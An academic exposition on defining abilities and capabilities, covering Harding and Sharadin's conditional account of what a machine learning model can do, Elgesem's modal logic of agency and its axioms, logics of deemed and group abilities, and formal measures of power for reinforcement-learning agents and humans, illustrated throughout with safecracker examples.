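Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to machine learning models, mainly large language models, although it seems unsuited to things that may have no will. They don't assume that these models are agents. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", in a special sense of the word.

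Harding and Sharadin first consider a simpler definition, which they think most researchers in the field use implicitly. A model can do a task if there are some *background conditions*, such as the wording of the prompt and the method for selecting the model's output, under which it does the task reliably. On this definition, a model that fails with one prompt can still have the capability if it succeeds reliably with another. But the definition also counts coincidental successes. Harding and Sharadin compare a man who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries but has only memorised which vases in the test are genuine. Similarly, if someone prompts a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks it for 23 + 34, its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

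They therefore add a condition in which being directed at a task stands in for trying. A model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions under which the following holds reliably across many examples of the task: *if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at doing the task, then the model succeeds*.

One proposed test of whether an output is directed at a task is to change the input. The output should change if the change matters to the task, and stay the same if it doesn't.

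| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Write "plus" instead of "+" | Directed at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only for the sum | answer changes | answer stays the same | yes |
| Also says to answer 57 to everything | answer stays the same | answer stays the same | no |
| Also says to answer with a random number from 50 to 60 | answer probably changes | answer probably changes | no |

A model can try to add and fail, because an output can be directed at adding and still be wrong. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their test has limits. For a task such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, and no behavioural test can distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. In such cases, researchers may have to examine the model's internals.

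An unwilling model can therefore fail a test of a capability it has. Suppose a model gets 100 addition problems, declines 80, and answers 19 of the other 20 correctly. It scores 19%, but it succeeded in 95% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin recommend discarding the 80 outputs that were not attempts, because they are not evidence that the model can't add. If the model attempts the problems and gets them wrong, this shows only that it fails under those background conditions. To conclude that it lacks the capability, evaluators would need it to try and fail under all other background conditions too, and in practice they can check only some. They also need enough attempts. If a model attempts only a narrow range of problems, its success rate on those is weak evidence about the rest, and if it attempts none, the test provides no evidence either way.

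The distinction between not trying and failing also applies to ways of improving a model's score. Harding and Sharadin suggest that putting a few solved examples in the prompt helps partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, whereas prompting it to reason step by step makes its attempts more likely to succeed. They also apply the distinction to training that uses people's ratings of a model's outputs to discourage harmful ones. After this training, a model produces hate speech much less often, but unusual prompts or a little further training can bring it back. They conclude that the training mostly changes whether the model tries to produce hate speech, not whether it would succeed if it tried.

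If a filter blocks every harmful output before it reaches the user, the model and filter together can't deliver hate speech, but the model alone still has the capability to produce it. Similarly, we still have the general ability to break a vase when it is wrapped in thick padding.

If the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, we would want to say that it had lost the capability. But the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, as it is for Larry. Harding and Sharadin say that their account could handle this by borrowing the act conditional analysis. An action would then count as practically available to a model to the extent that the model is likely to produce a text that amounts to doing it. This likelihood depends on the prompt, so an action that is almost never available after an ordinary request may be available after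 a strange one. A model that merely refuses most requests would be like the thief who made a promise, and a model would be like Larry only if no prompt could get it to attempt the action.

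## How can a capability be defined relative to a goal?

Harding and Sharadin test whether a machine learning model's output is directed at a task, not whether the model wants anything. The logician Dag Elgesem had already based a general theory of action on a similar idea, first in his 1993 thesis and then in *The modal logic of agency* (1997). In his theory, to bring something about is to exercise control towards a goal, and to be able to bring it about is to have that control, whether or not one exercises it. Such a capability is *goal-relative* because it concerns an outcome as something the agent steers towards, not just as something that might happen.

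### Control without intention

Elgesem took his notion of a goal from Gerd Sommerhoff, who studied goal-directed behaviour in living systems. For Sommerhoff, behaviour is goal-directed if it suits the circumstances and, within limits, would have changed to suit them had they been different. For example, a thief who opens a safe by listening to the lock stops the dial at 4, 1 and 7 because he hears a click at each number. If the combination had been 582, he would have stopped at 5, 8 and 2. We can establish this without knowing what he is thinking.

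The goal therefore doesn't have to be conscious. Troquard's *Reasoning about coalitional agency and ability in the logics of "bringing-it-about"* says that Elgesem also relied on Harry Frankfurt's view that action is behaviour that the agent guides, and that this guidance need not involve an intention. Frankfurt's example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. He may never touch the wheel, but he is guiding the car because he is ready to correct it if it drifts.

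The theory's implications for luck are less clear. A thief who dials 417 at random would have dialled 417 whatever the combination was. By Sommerhoff's standard, he controlled where the dial stopped but not whether the safe opened. Yet *Tracking and managing deemed abilities* equates Elgesem's notion of ability with Mele's simple ability, which even an accidental success is enough to show.

Elgesem's formal system leaves these readings open. Governatori and Rotolo mention in *On the Axiomatisation of Elgesem's Logic of Agency and Ability* (2005) that he introduced extra functions to deal with accidents and avoidability, but his definitions of doing and being able don't use them. Whoever applies the logic has to decide whether the lucky thief brought it about that the safe is open.

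### One function for doing and being able

We have already met the function at the centre of the system, which Elgesem used to accommodate Kenny's claims about "can". It takes a goal A and a world w, and f(A, w) is the set of worlds in which the agent realises the ability it has at w to reach A. A goal is a statement, so we can treat it as the set of worlds where it is true. With only one agent we can drop the subscript i and write:

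- E A is true at w if and only if w is in f(A, w).
- C A, "the agent is able to bring it about that A", is true at w if and only if f(A, w) is not empty.

So the agent is able to reach a goal if its control would succeed in some world, and it brings the goal about if the actual world is one of those. Elgesem places three conditions on f, where W is the set of all worlds:

- *Success*: f(A, w) ⊆ A. Wherever the agent realises its ability to reach a goal, the goal is true.
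- *Aggregation*: f(A, w) ∩ f(B, w) ⊆ f(A ∩ B, w). Wherever it realises its ability to reach A and also its ability to reach B, it realises an ability to reach both together.
- *Avoidability*: f(W, w) = ∅. It has no ability to reach a goal that is true in every world.

A model with three worlds shows how this works. In world 1 a thief opens a safe, in world 2 a clerk opens it, and in world 3 it stays shut. Let A be the goal "the safe is open", so A = {1, 2}. Let f(A, w) = {1} for every world w, and let f be empty for every other goal.

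| World | What happens | A | E A | C A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The thief opens the safe. | true | true | true |
| 2 | The clerk opens the safe. | true | false | true |
| 3 | The safe stays shut. | false | false | true |

All three conditions hold. The set {1} is a subset of {1, 2}, and f(W, w) is empty. Aggregation could fail only if two different goals had worlds in common under f, and here f is nonempty only for A. In every world the thief is able to open the safe, but he does so only in world 1. In world 2 his goal is true and he is able to bring it about, but he doesn't, because world 2 is not in f(A, 2).

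In this model, an outcome can also be true without the agent being able to bring it about. "The clerk opens the safe" is the set {2}. It is true in world 2, but f({2}, 2) is empty, so the thief lacks the ability to make the clerk open the safe.

f({1}, w) is empty too, so the thief can bring it about that the safe is open, but not that he is the one who opens it, even though {1} is exactly the set of worlds where he does. We can fix this by setting f({1}, w) = {1}, which satisfies all the conditions, but the logic doesn't require it. Each goal has its own entry in f, and the entries are independent apart from the three conditions, so whoever builds the model has to supply the abilities, as in KARO.

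### The axioms, and what they leave out

Elgesem's axioms, added to ordinary propositional logic, are:

- ¬C⊤
- E A ∧ E B → E(A ∧ B)
- E A → A
- E A → C A

As before, ⊤ is a statement that is always true and ⊥ one that is always false. Two rules also let us replace a goal after E or C with any logically equivalent one. It follows that nobody brings about a logical truth, because E⊤ would imply C⊤, and that nobody brings about a contradiction, because E⊥ would imply ⊥.

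Chellas's operator obeys a further principle, that whoever brings about two things together brings about each of them, or E(A ∧ B) → E A ∧ E B. Elgesem had to reject it, as Governatori and Rotolo explain, because no agent could then do anything:

1. Suppose that E A is true for some A.
2. A is logically equivalent to A ∧ ⊤, so E(A ∧ ⊤) is true.
3. By the extra principle, E⊤ is true.
4. But ¬E⊤ follows from the axioms, which is a contradiction.

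Rejecting the principle also makes sense in examples. Suppose a thief opens a safe in a dark room during a power cut. He has made it true that the safe is open and the lights are off, but he had nothing to do with the lights being off.

Abilities don't combine the way actions do. If a thief has time to open only one of two safes, he is able to open the left one and able to open the right one. The sets f(left, w) and f(right, w) have no world in common, so the aggregation condition doesn't imply that he is able to open both.

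The axiom ¬C⊤ covers only part of what Elgesem meant by avoidability. He also meant that the agent might not have brought about A if it had behaved differently. This is weaker than requiring that A might not have happened. The thief whose partner is ready to dial 417 satisfies the weaker requirement, because if he had held back, his partner would have opened the safe instead. Governatori and Rotolo also attribute a stronger view to Elgesem, that the agent's action is causally necessary for the goal. Taken literally, this implies that the thief doesn't bring about the opening, since the safe would have opened without him. The weaker requirement seems better as an account of doing, but causal necessity is closer to what we need for discretion.

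### Opportunity as doing or refraining

Elgesem separated ability from opportunity, which he defined using E:

Opportunity A ↔ (E¬A ∨ A)

This looks strange until we replace A with E A, to ask whether the agent has an opportunity to *bring about* A:

Opportunity E A ↔ (E¬E A ∨ E A)

The right-hand side means that the agent either brings about A or brings it about that it does not bring about A. This is the "does or refrains" formula from stit logic, where it is equivalent to being able to act. Elgesem instead uses it to define having an opportunity, and treats ability separately.

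In the model above, E A is true only in world 1, so ¬E A is the set {2, 3}. Because f({2, 3}, w) is empty, the thief never refrains. He has an opportunity to open the safe only in world 1, where he opens it. In worlds 2 and 3 he has the ability but not the opportunity.

We can describe a thief who deliberately leaves the safe alone in world 3 by setting f({2, 3}, w) = {3}. He then has an opportunity in world 3, because he refrains there. He still has none in world 2, which fits the story if he is behind a grille while the clerk works the dial.

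The definition gives worse results when an agent neither succeeds nor holds back. A golfer who misses a short putt doesn't hole it, but he doesn't bring it about that he misses either, since he was trying to hole it. By the definition, he had no opportunity to hole it. The definition also implies that the guard who forgets to lock the safe had no opportunity to lock it, unless his forgetting served some goal. Von Wright avoided both results by counting forgetting and failed attempts as forbearing.

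Governatori and Rotolo object for a different reason. On a common view, an agent acts successfully when it has both the ability and the opportunity, so opportunity should add something to ability. But Elgesem derives doing, ability and opportunity from a single function, so he hasn't explained action as a combination of independent parts.

### The missing axiom

A list of axioms is *complete* for a class of models if we can prove from it every formula that is true in all of those models. Elgesem claimed that his list was complete but only sketched a proof. Governatori and Rotolo showed that it is not, because the axioms don't imply ¬C⊥, "nobody is able to bring about the impossible".

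In Elgesem's models, ¬C⊥ is always true. The formula ⊥ is true in no world, so it corresponds to the empty set. By the success condition, f(∅, w) is a subset of ∅, so it is also empty and C⊥ is false.

To show that the axioms don't imply it, Governatori and Rotolo used *neighbourhood models*. These have no function f. Instead, each world has one list of the goals that the agent brings about there and another list of those it is able to bring about. Their counterexample has a single world w:

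- The list of goals the agent brings about is empty.
- The list of goals it is able to bring about has one entry, the impossible goal ∅.

All four axioms are true in this model. The necessary goal {w} is not on the list of abilities, so ¬C⊤ is true. The other three axioms are conditionals that could be false only if the agent brought something about, and it brings about nothing. Since goals are sets of worlds, replacing one with a logically equivalent goal makes no difference. Everything we can prove from the axioms is therefore true in the model, but ¬C⊥ is false, so we can't prove it from them.

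Adding ¬C⊥ as a fifth axiom fills the gap. Governatori and Rotolo proved that the extended list is complete for Elgesem's models. The gap had gone unnoticed partly because the axiom E A → A already rules out E⊥. There is no corresponding axiom C A → A, because an agent can have an ability it isn't using.

They also ask whether we should want the new axiom. If having an ability means that one would succeed in the right circumstances, someone might claim to have the ability to bring about the impossible and say that the circumstances are never right. They reply that such an ability would be empty. But they see other uses of C for which ¬C⊥ is too strong. A legislator can draft a law that requires people both to smoke and not to smoke, and a programmer can write an instruction that divides by zero, though nobody can comply with the law and no machine can carry out the instruction.

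These examples don't show that anyone is able to do the impossible. The legislator can bring about the existence of a draft, and the draft's existence is not contradictory. If C means ability and its goal is the state of affairs the agent would bring about, the fifth axiom should stay.

### One jump of 8.90 metres

Under the axiom E A → C A, a single success is enough for ability. Elgesem defended this with the example of the American long jumper Bob Beamon, who jumped 8.90 metres at the 1968 Olympics. As Troquard reports the argument, Beamon exercised control towards a goal, and we would not deny that he brought it about that he jumped that far that day, or that he had the ability to do so. An agent may therefore have an ability that is exercised only once.

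Kenny would disagree, since he required repeatability. In Troquard's version of his view, an agent has an ability only if it could bring about the result whenever it tried. In Herzig and colleagues' less strict version, the agent usually succeeds when it tries under normal conditions. They say that no logic has yet captured Kenny's notion satisfactorily.

Beamon is a better example for Elgesem than a novice who hits the bullseye. As with Kenny's man on the tightrope, luck does not explain his success, because nobody jumps 8.90 metres without extraordinary skill. But a jumper who lands at 8.90 once and well short of it every other time has not shown that he can do it again.

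Asking when the agent has the ability clarifies the dispute. In Elgesem's logic, C A is true or false at a world, and a world includes what the agent does there. E A → C A means only that Beamon was able to jump 8.90 metres on that occasion, which is close to von Wright's "can do" of success. Kenny was interested in what von Wright called the "can do" of ability, which an agent keeps from one occasion to the next. Elgesem's sense is enough for a historian who wants to know whether the record was Beamon's own achievement, but a coach choosing a team for the following week needs to know which abilities the athletes will still have.

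By Chellas's definition, and in coalition logic, Beamon wasn't able to jump that far even on the day he did, because none of his choices guaranteed it. Troquard also points out that in coalition logic an agent has the ability just *before* acting and may no longer have it once the action is under way, whereas in Elgesem's logic the agent has it at the moment of success.

Troquard grants that Beamon probably didn't intend to jump exactly 8.90 metres. If Beamon's goal was to jump as far as he could, we can't infer that he brought about a jump of 8.90 metres, because the logic lets us replace a goal only with a logically equivalent one. To get Elgesem's result, we must count "I jump 8.90 metres" as a separate goal, in the wide sense of "goal" that doesn't require awareness.

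This makes the notion of a goal rather broad. If every result of a controlled effort counts as a goal, then the dent that Beamon left in the sand was a goal too. Sommerhoff's test is more selective. If the wind had dropped, Beamon would have adjusted his run to go as far as possible, not to land at 8.90 metres. By that test, the exact distance was a result of his control but not its goal, so Elgesem's argument works better for "Beamon makes a very long jump" than for a jump of exactly 8.90 metres.

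### Abilities that last until something counts against them

Elgesem's logic has no way to express time, so it can't tell us whether an ability shown on Tuesday is still there on Wednesday. *Tracking and managing deemed abilities* adds this. Its subject is what an agent is *deemed* able to do on the evidence so far, and it uses three operators for an agent or group G:

- CAN_G A means that G is deemed able to bring about A.
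- CONF_G A means that the present situation confirms this ability.
- DISC_G A means that the present situation disconfirms it.

A confirmation makes CAN_G A true at once, and a disconfirmation makes it false, so no situation can both confirm and disconfirm an ability. An agent who is deemed able stays so until a disconfirmation occurs, if one ever does, and an agent who isn't deemed able stays so until a confirmation. An agent is deemed able only if there is a confirmation now or there was one in the past.

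The logic doesn't specify what counts as evidence. In the version that extends Elgesem's logic, bringing something about confirms the ability to do so, and trying and failing disconfirms it. If Att_G A means "G attempts to bring about A", the axioms are E_G A → CONF_G A and Att_G A ∧ ¬E_G A → DISC_G A. For example, a locksmith's week might look like this, where A is "a safe of this make is open".

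| Day | What she does | Evidence | Deemed able afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | She has never tried one. | none | no |
| Tuesday | She opens one. | confirmation | yes |
| Wednesday | She is on holiday. | none | yes |
| Thursday | She tries to open one and fails. | disconfirmation | no |
| Friday | She is ill. | none | no |

On Wednesday she has no opportunity to open a safe, but she is still able to open one. The logic is therefore closer to what Mele calls a *general practical ability*, which we attribute to people without a particular occasion in mind. Under this logic, Beamon would be able to jump 8.90 metres from the day of his record until he next tried for that distance and fell short. This fits Elgesem's view that a single success is enough, and partly fits Kenny's, since Beamon would lose the ability when he failed to repeat the jump.

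But only the most recent evidence matters. A golfer who holes 99 putts and misses the hundredth counts as unable to putt, while a novice who misses 99 and holes the hundredth counts as able. Neither verdict is what Kenny wanted. The three operators leave the choice of evidence open, so we could instead count a situation as confirming an ability when the agent has succeeded in, say, eight of its last ten attempts. The logic would then keep track of the verdicts, but they would depend mostly on our rule about attempts.

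Requiring a confirmation for every deemed ability can also exclude agents who are in fact able. If the locksmith finished a long training course on Monday and would now open the safe at her first attempt, she still isn't deemed able unless her certificate counts as a confirmation. The paper does allow evidence of this kind, and mentions contracts, registrations and medical reports.

A thief who hides his skill has an ability that nobody deems him to have. If the police ask him to open a safe and he only pretends to try, he has made no attempt, so by the axiom his failure does not disconfirm his ability. The police may mistake the pretence for an attempt and record a disconfirmation anyway. The operators describe what the evidence supports, but someone still has to judge which performances were attempts.

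One example in the paper is an online marketplace for rare books and records. A customer wants two original copies of *Robinson Crusoe*, and three sellers each list one. The marketplace asks the first and second sellers for a copy each, but the second can't deliver because it has no stock of its own and buys from the third, which has temporarily closed. The second seller may have filled every order until then, but those sales showed only that it could deliver while another seller was open.

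The manager of such a marketplace can also change what a seller is deemed able to do, for instance after hearing that it has closed. The manager would then have to withdraw the deemed abilities of every group that includes the seller, since the other members might have needed it. If a seller agrees to send a book by Friday and doesn't, that also counts as a disconfirmation, even though the seller might manage it on Monday.

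### Evidence about groups

Troquard extended Elgesem's logic from single agents to groups, which he calls coalitions. The main addition is an axiom about what two groups show when they act at the same time:

E_G A ∧ E_H B → C_{G ∪ H}(A ∧ B)

If one thief opens the safe while another disables the alarm, it follows that together they can bring about both results, even if neither knew the other was there. The inference holds only if they act at the same time. If John turns a light on and Mary turns it off an hour later, it doesn't follow that they can make it both on and off at once.

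A group can therefore have a shared goal, in the wide sense, without having agreed on it. Troquard gives the example of two scholars who start talking during a conference break and wander into the park together, though neither suggested a walk. The empty group has no goals and so no abilities.

Logicians disagree about whether an agent who gets another to act also brings about the result. If a gang leader makes a safecracker open a safe, Chellas's principle implies that the leader opens it too. Some other logicians reserve E for direct action and conclude that the leader does not open it. Elgesem only declined to accept Chellas's inference. Herzig and colleagues report Troquard's suggestion that the leader and the safecracker bring about the safe's opening together.

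### Measuring ability over many goals

In all these logics, an agent either is or isn't able to reach a given goal. We can also measure how well placed an agent is to reach whatever goals it turns out to have. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2021) defines such a measure, called POWER, for reinforcement learning, where an agent moves between the states of an environment and collects rewards.

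A *reward function* R assigns a number to each state, and so plays the part of a goal. The *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V*_R(s, γ) is the *optimal value* of state s, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from s onwards if it always makes the best choice for R. If D is a probability distribution over reward functions, then

POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over R drawn from D, of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

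We subtract R(s) because the agent can't change which state it is in now. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total over all future steps into an average per step, so if every reward is between 0 and 1, POWER is too.

Suppose a thief knows the combination, is standing at the dial and has one attempt, after which the safe stays permanently open or shut. Let D give each of these two final states a reward chosen independently and at random between 0 and 1.

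1. Whichever state has the larger reward, the thief can reach it. Call that reward m.
2. He collects m at every step from the next one on, so V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) = γm + γ²m + γ³m + ... = mγ/(1 − γ).
3. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves m.
4. The average of the larger of two such random numbers is 2/3, so his POWER is 2/3.

If the thief is behind a grille and the safe will stay shut whatever he does, he collects the reward for "shut", which is 1/2 on average. His POWER is therefore 1/2, even though he has no influence over the safe. If he could choose among k final states, his POWER would be k/(k + 1), which is 3/4 for three states.

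The thief who doesn't know the number has the same POWER as the one who does. Dialling 417 is the best choice under any reward function that favours "open", and the optimal value is calculated as if he makes that choice. POWER therefore assumes perfect knowledge of the environment and perfect skill in choosing.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure that builds in the limits of both. They want AI agents to increase the power of the people around them, so they need to know what people can actually achieve, given their bounded rationality and the social norms they follow. In simplified form, let V_h(s, g) be the probability that person h, starting in state s with goal g, reaches it by behaving as such a person is likely to behave. Their measure of h's power is

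W_h(s) = log₂ of the sum, over all goals g, of V_h(s, g)^ζ

Setting the exponent ζ above 1 gives more weight to goals that the person reaches reliably. With ζ = 2, one certain goal contributes 1 to the sum, while two goals with a probability of 1/2 each contribute only 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Because of the logarithm, someone who can reach each of N goals with certainty has a power of log₂ N, so doubling the number of goals adds 1 to their power.

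Let the only goals be "the safe is open" and "the safe is shut", with ζ = 2. A thief who doesn't know the number has one chance in 1,000 of opening the safe if that is his goal, but he can be sure of leaving it shut.

| Thief | POWER | Sum of V_h(s, g)² | W_h(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the dial, knows the number | 2/3 | 1² + 1² = 2 | 1 |
| At the dial, doesn't know the number | 2/3 | 0.001² + 1² = 1.000001 | about 0.0000014 |
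| Behind the grille, safe stays shut | 1/2 | 0² + 1² = 1 | 0 |

POWER gives the ignorant thief the same score as the one who knows the combination, while Heitzig and Potham's measure gives him almost the same score as the one behind the grille. Heitzig and Potham's measure is clearly better for predicting what the thieves will achieve, but POWER is more useful for working out what they *could* achieve with a little information, because it shows how much there is to gain from telling the ignorant thief the combination.

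We can lower the ignorant thief's POWER to about 0.5002 by merging the 1,000 settings into one action, "dial some number", which opens the safe with a probability of 0.001. We then represent his ignorance by how we set up the model, as with Kenny's pack of cards. We can model shaking hands similarly, by making it uncertain which number the dial stops at. Heitzig and Potham's measure includes ignorance in the model of how the person behaves, so we can keep the 1,000 settings separate. But the measure is only as good as that model, and it is usually harder to predict how someone will behave than to find the best thing they could do.

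Both measures also depend on which goals we include. If every reward function in D gave "shut" a reward of 1 and "open" a reward of 0, the thief behind the grille would have a POWER of 1, the highest possible, just because what he wants would happen anyway. Barry's objection to calling lucky people powerful applies here. Drawing the rewards for the two states in the same way avoids this, because "open" then has the higher reward as often as "shut" does. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, splitting "the safe is open" into "open before noon" and "open after noon" would raise the power of a thief who can choose when to open it, even though this only describes his goals in more detail.

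Heitzig and Potham's measure can give different values to agents who control nothing. If a clerk tosses a coin to decide whether to open the safe, a thief behind the grille has a probability of 1/2 of getting whichever result he wants. The sum is then 1/2 and his power is −1, compared with 0 when the safe is certain to stay shut, although he has no influence in either case. The difference comes from the exponent, which gives more weight to reliable results whether or not the agent is responsible for their reliability.

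A total over many goals also hides which goals an agent can reach. Suppose the goals are "the safe is open" and "I am out in the street". One thief knows the combination but can't get out of the room, and another can walk out but can't open the safe. In each case the sum is 1² + 0² = 1, so both have a power of 0. The owner of the money has reason to worry about only the first thief, and to identify him he needs to ask about a single goal, as Elgesem did.
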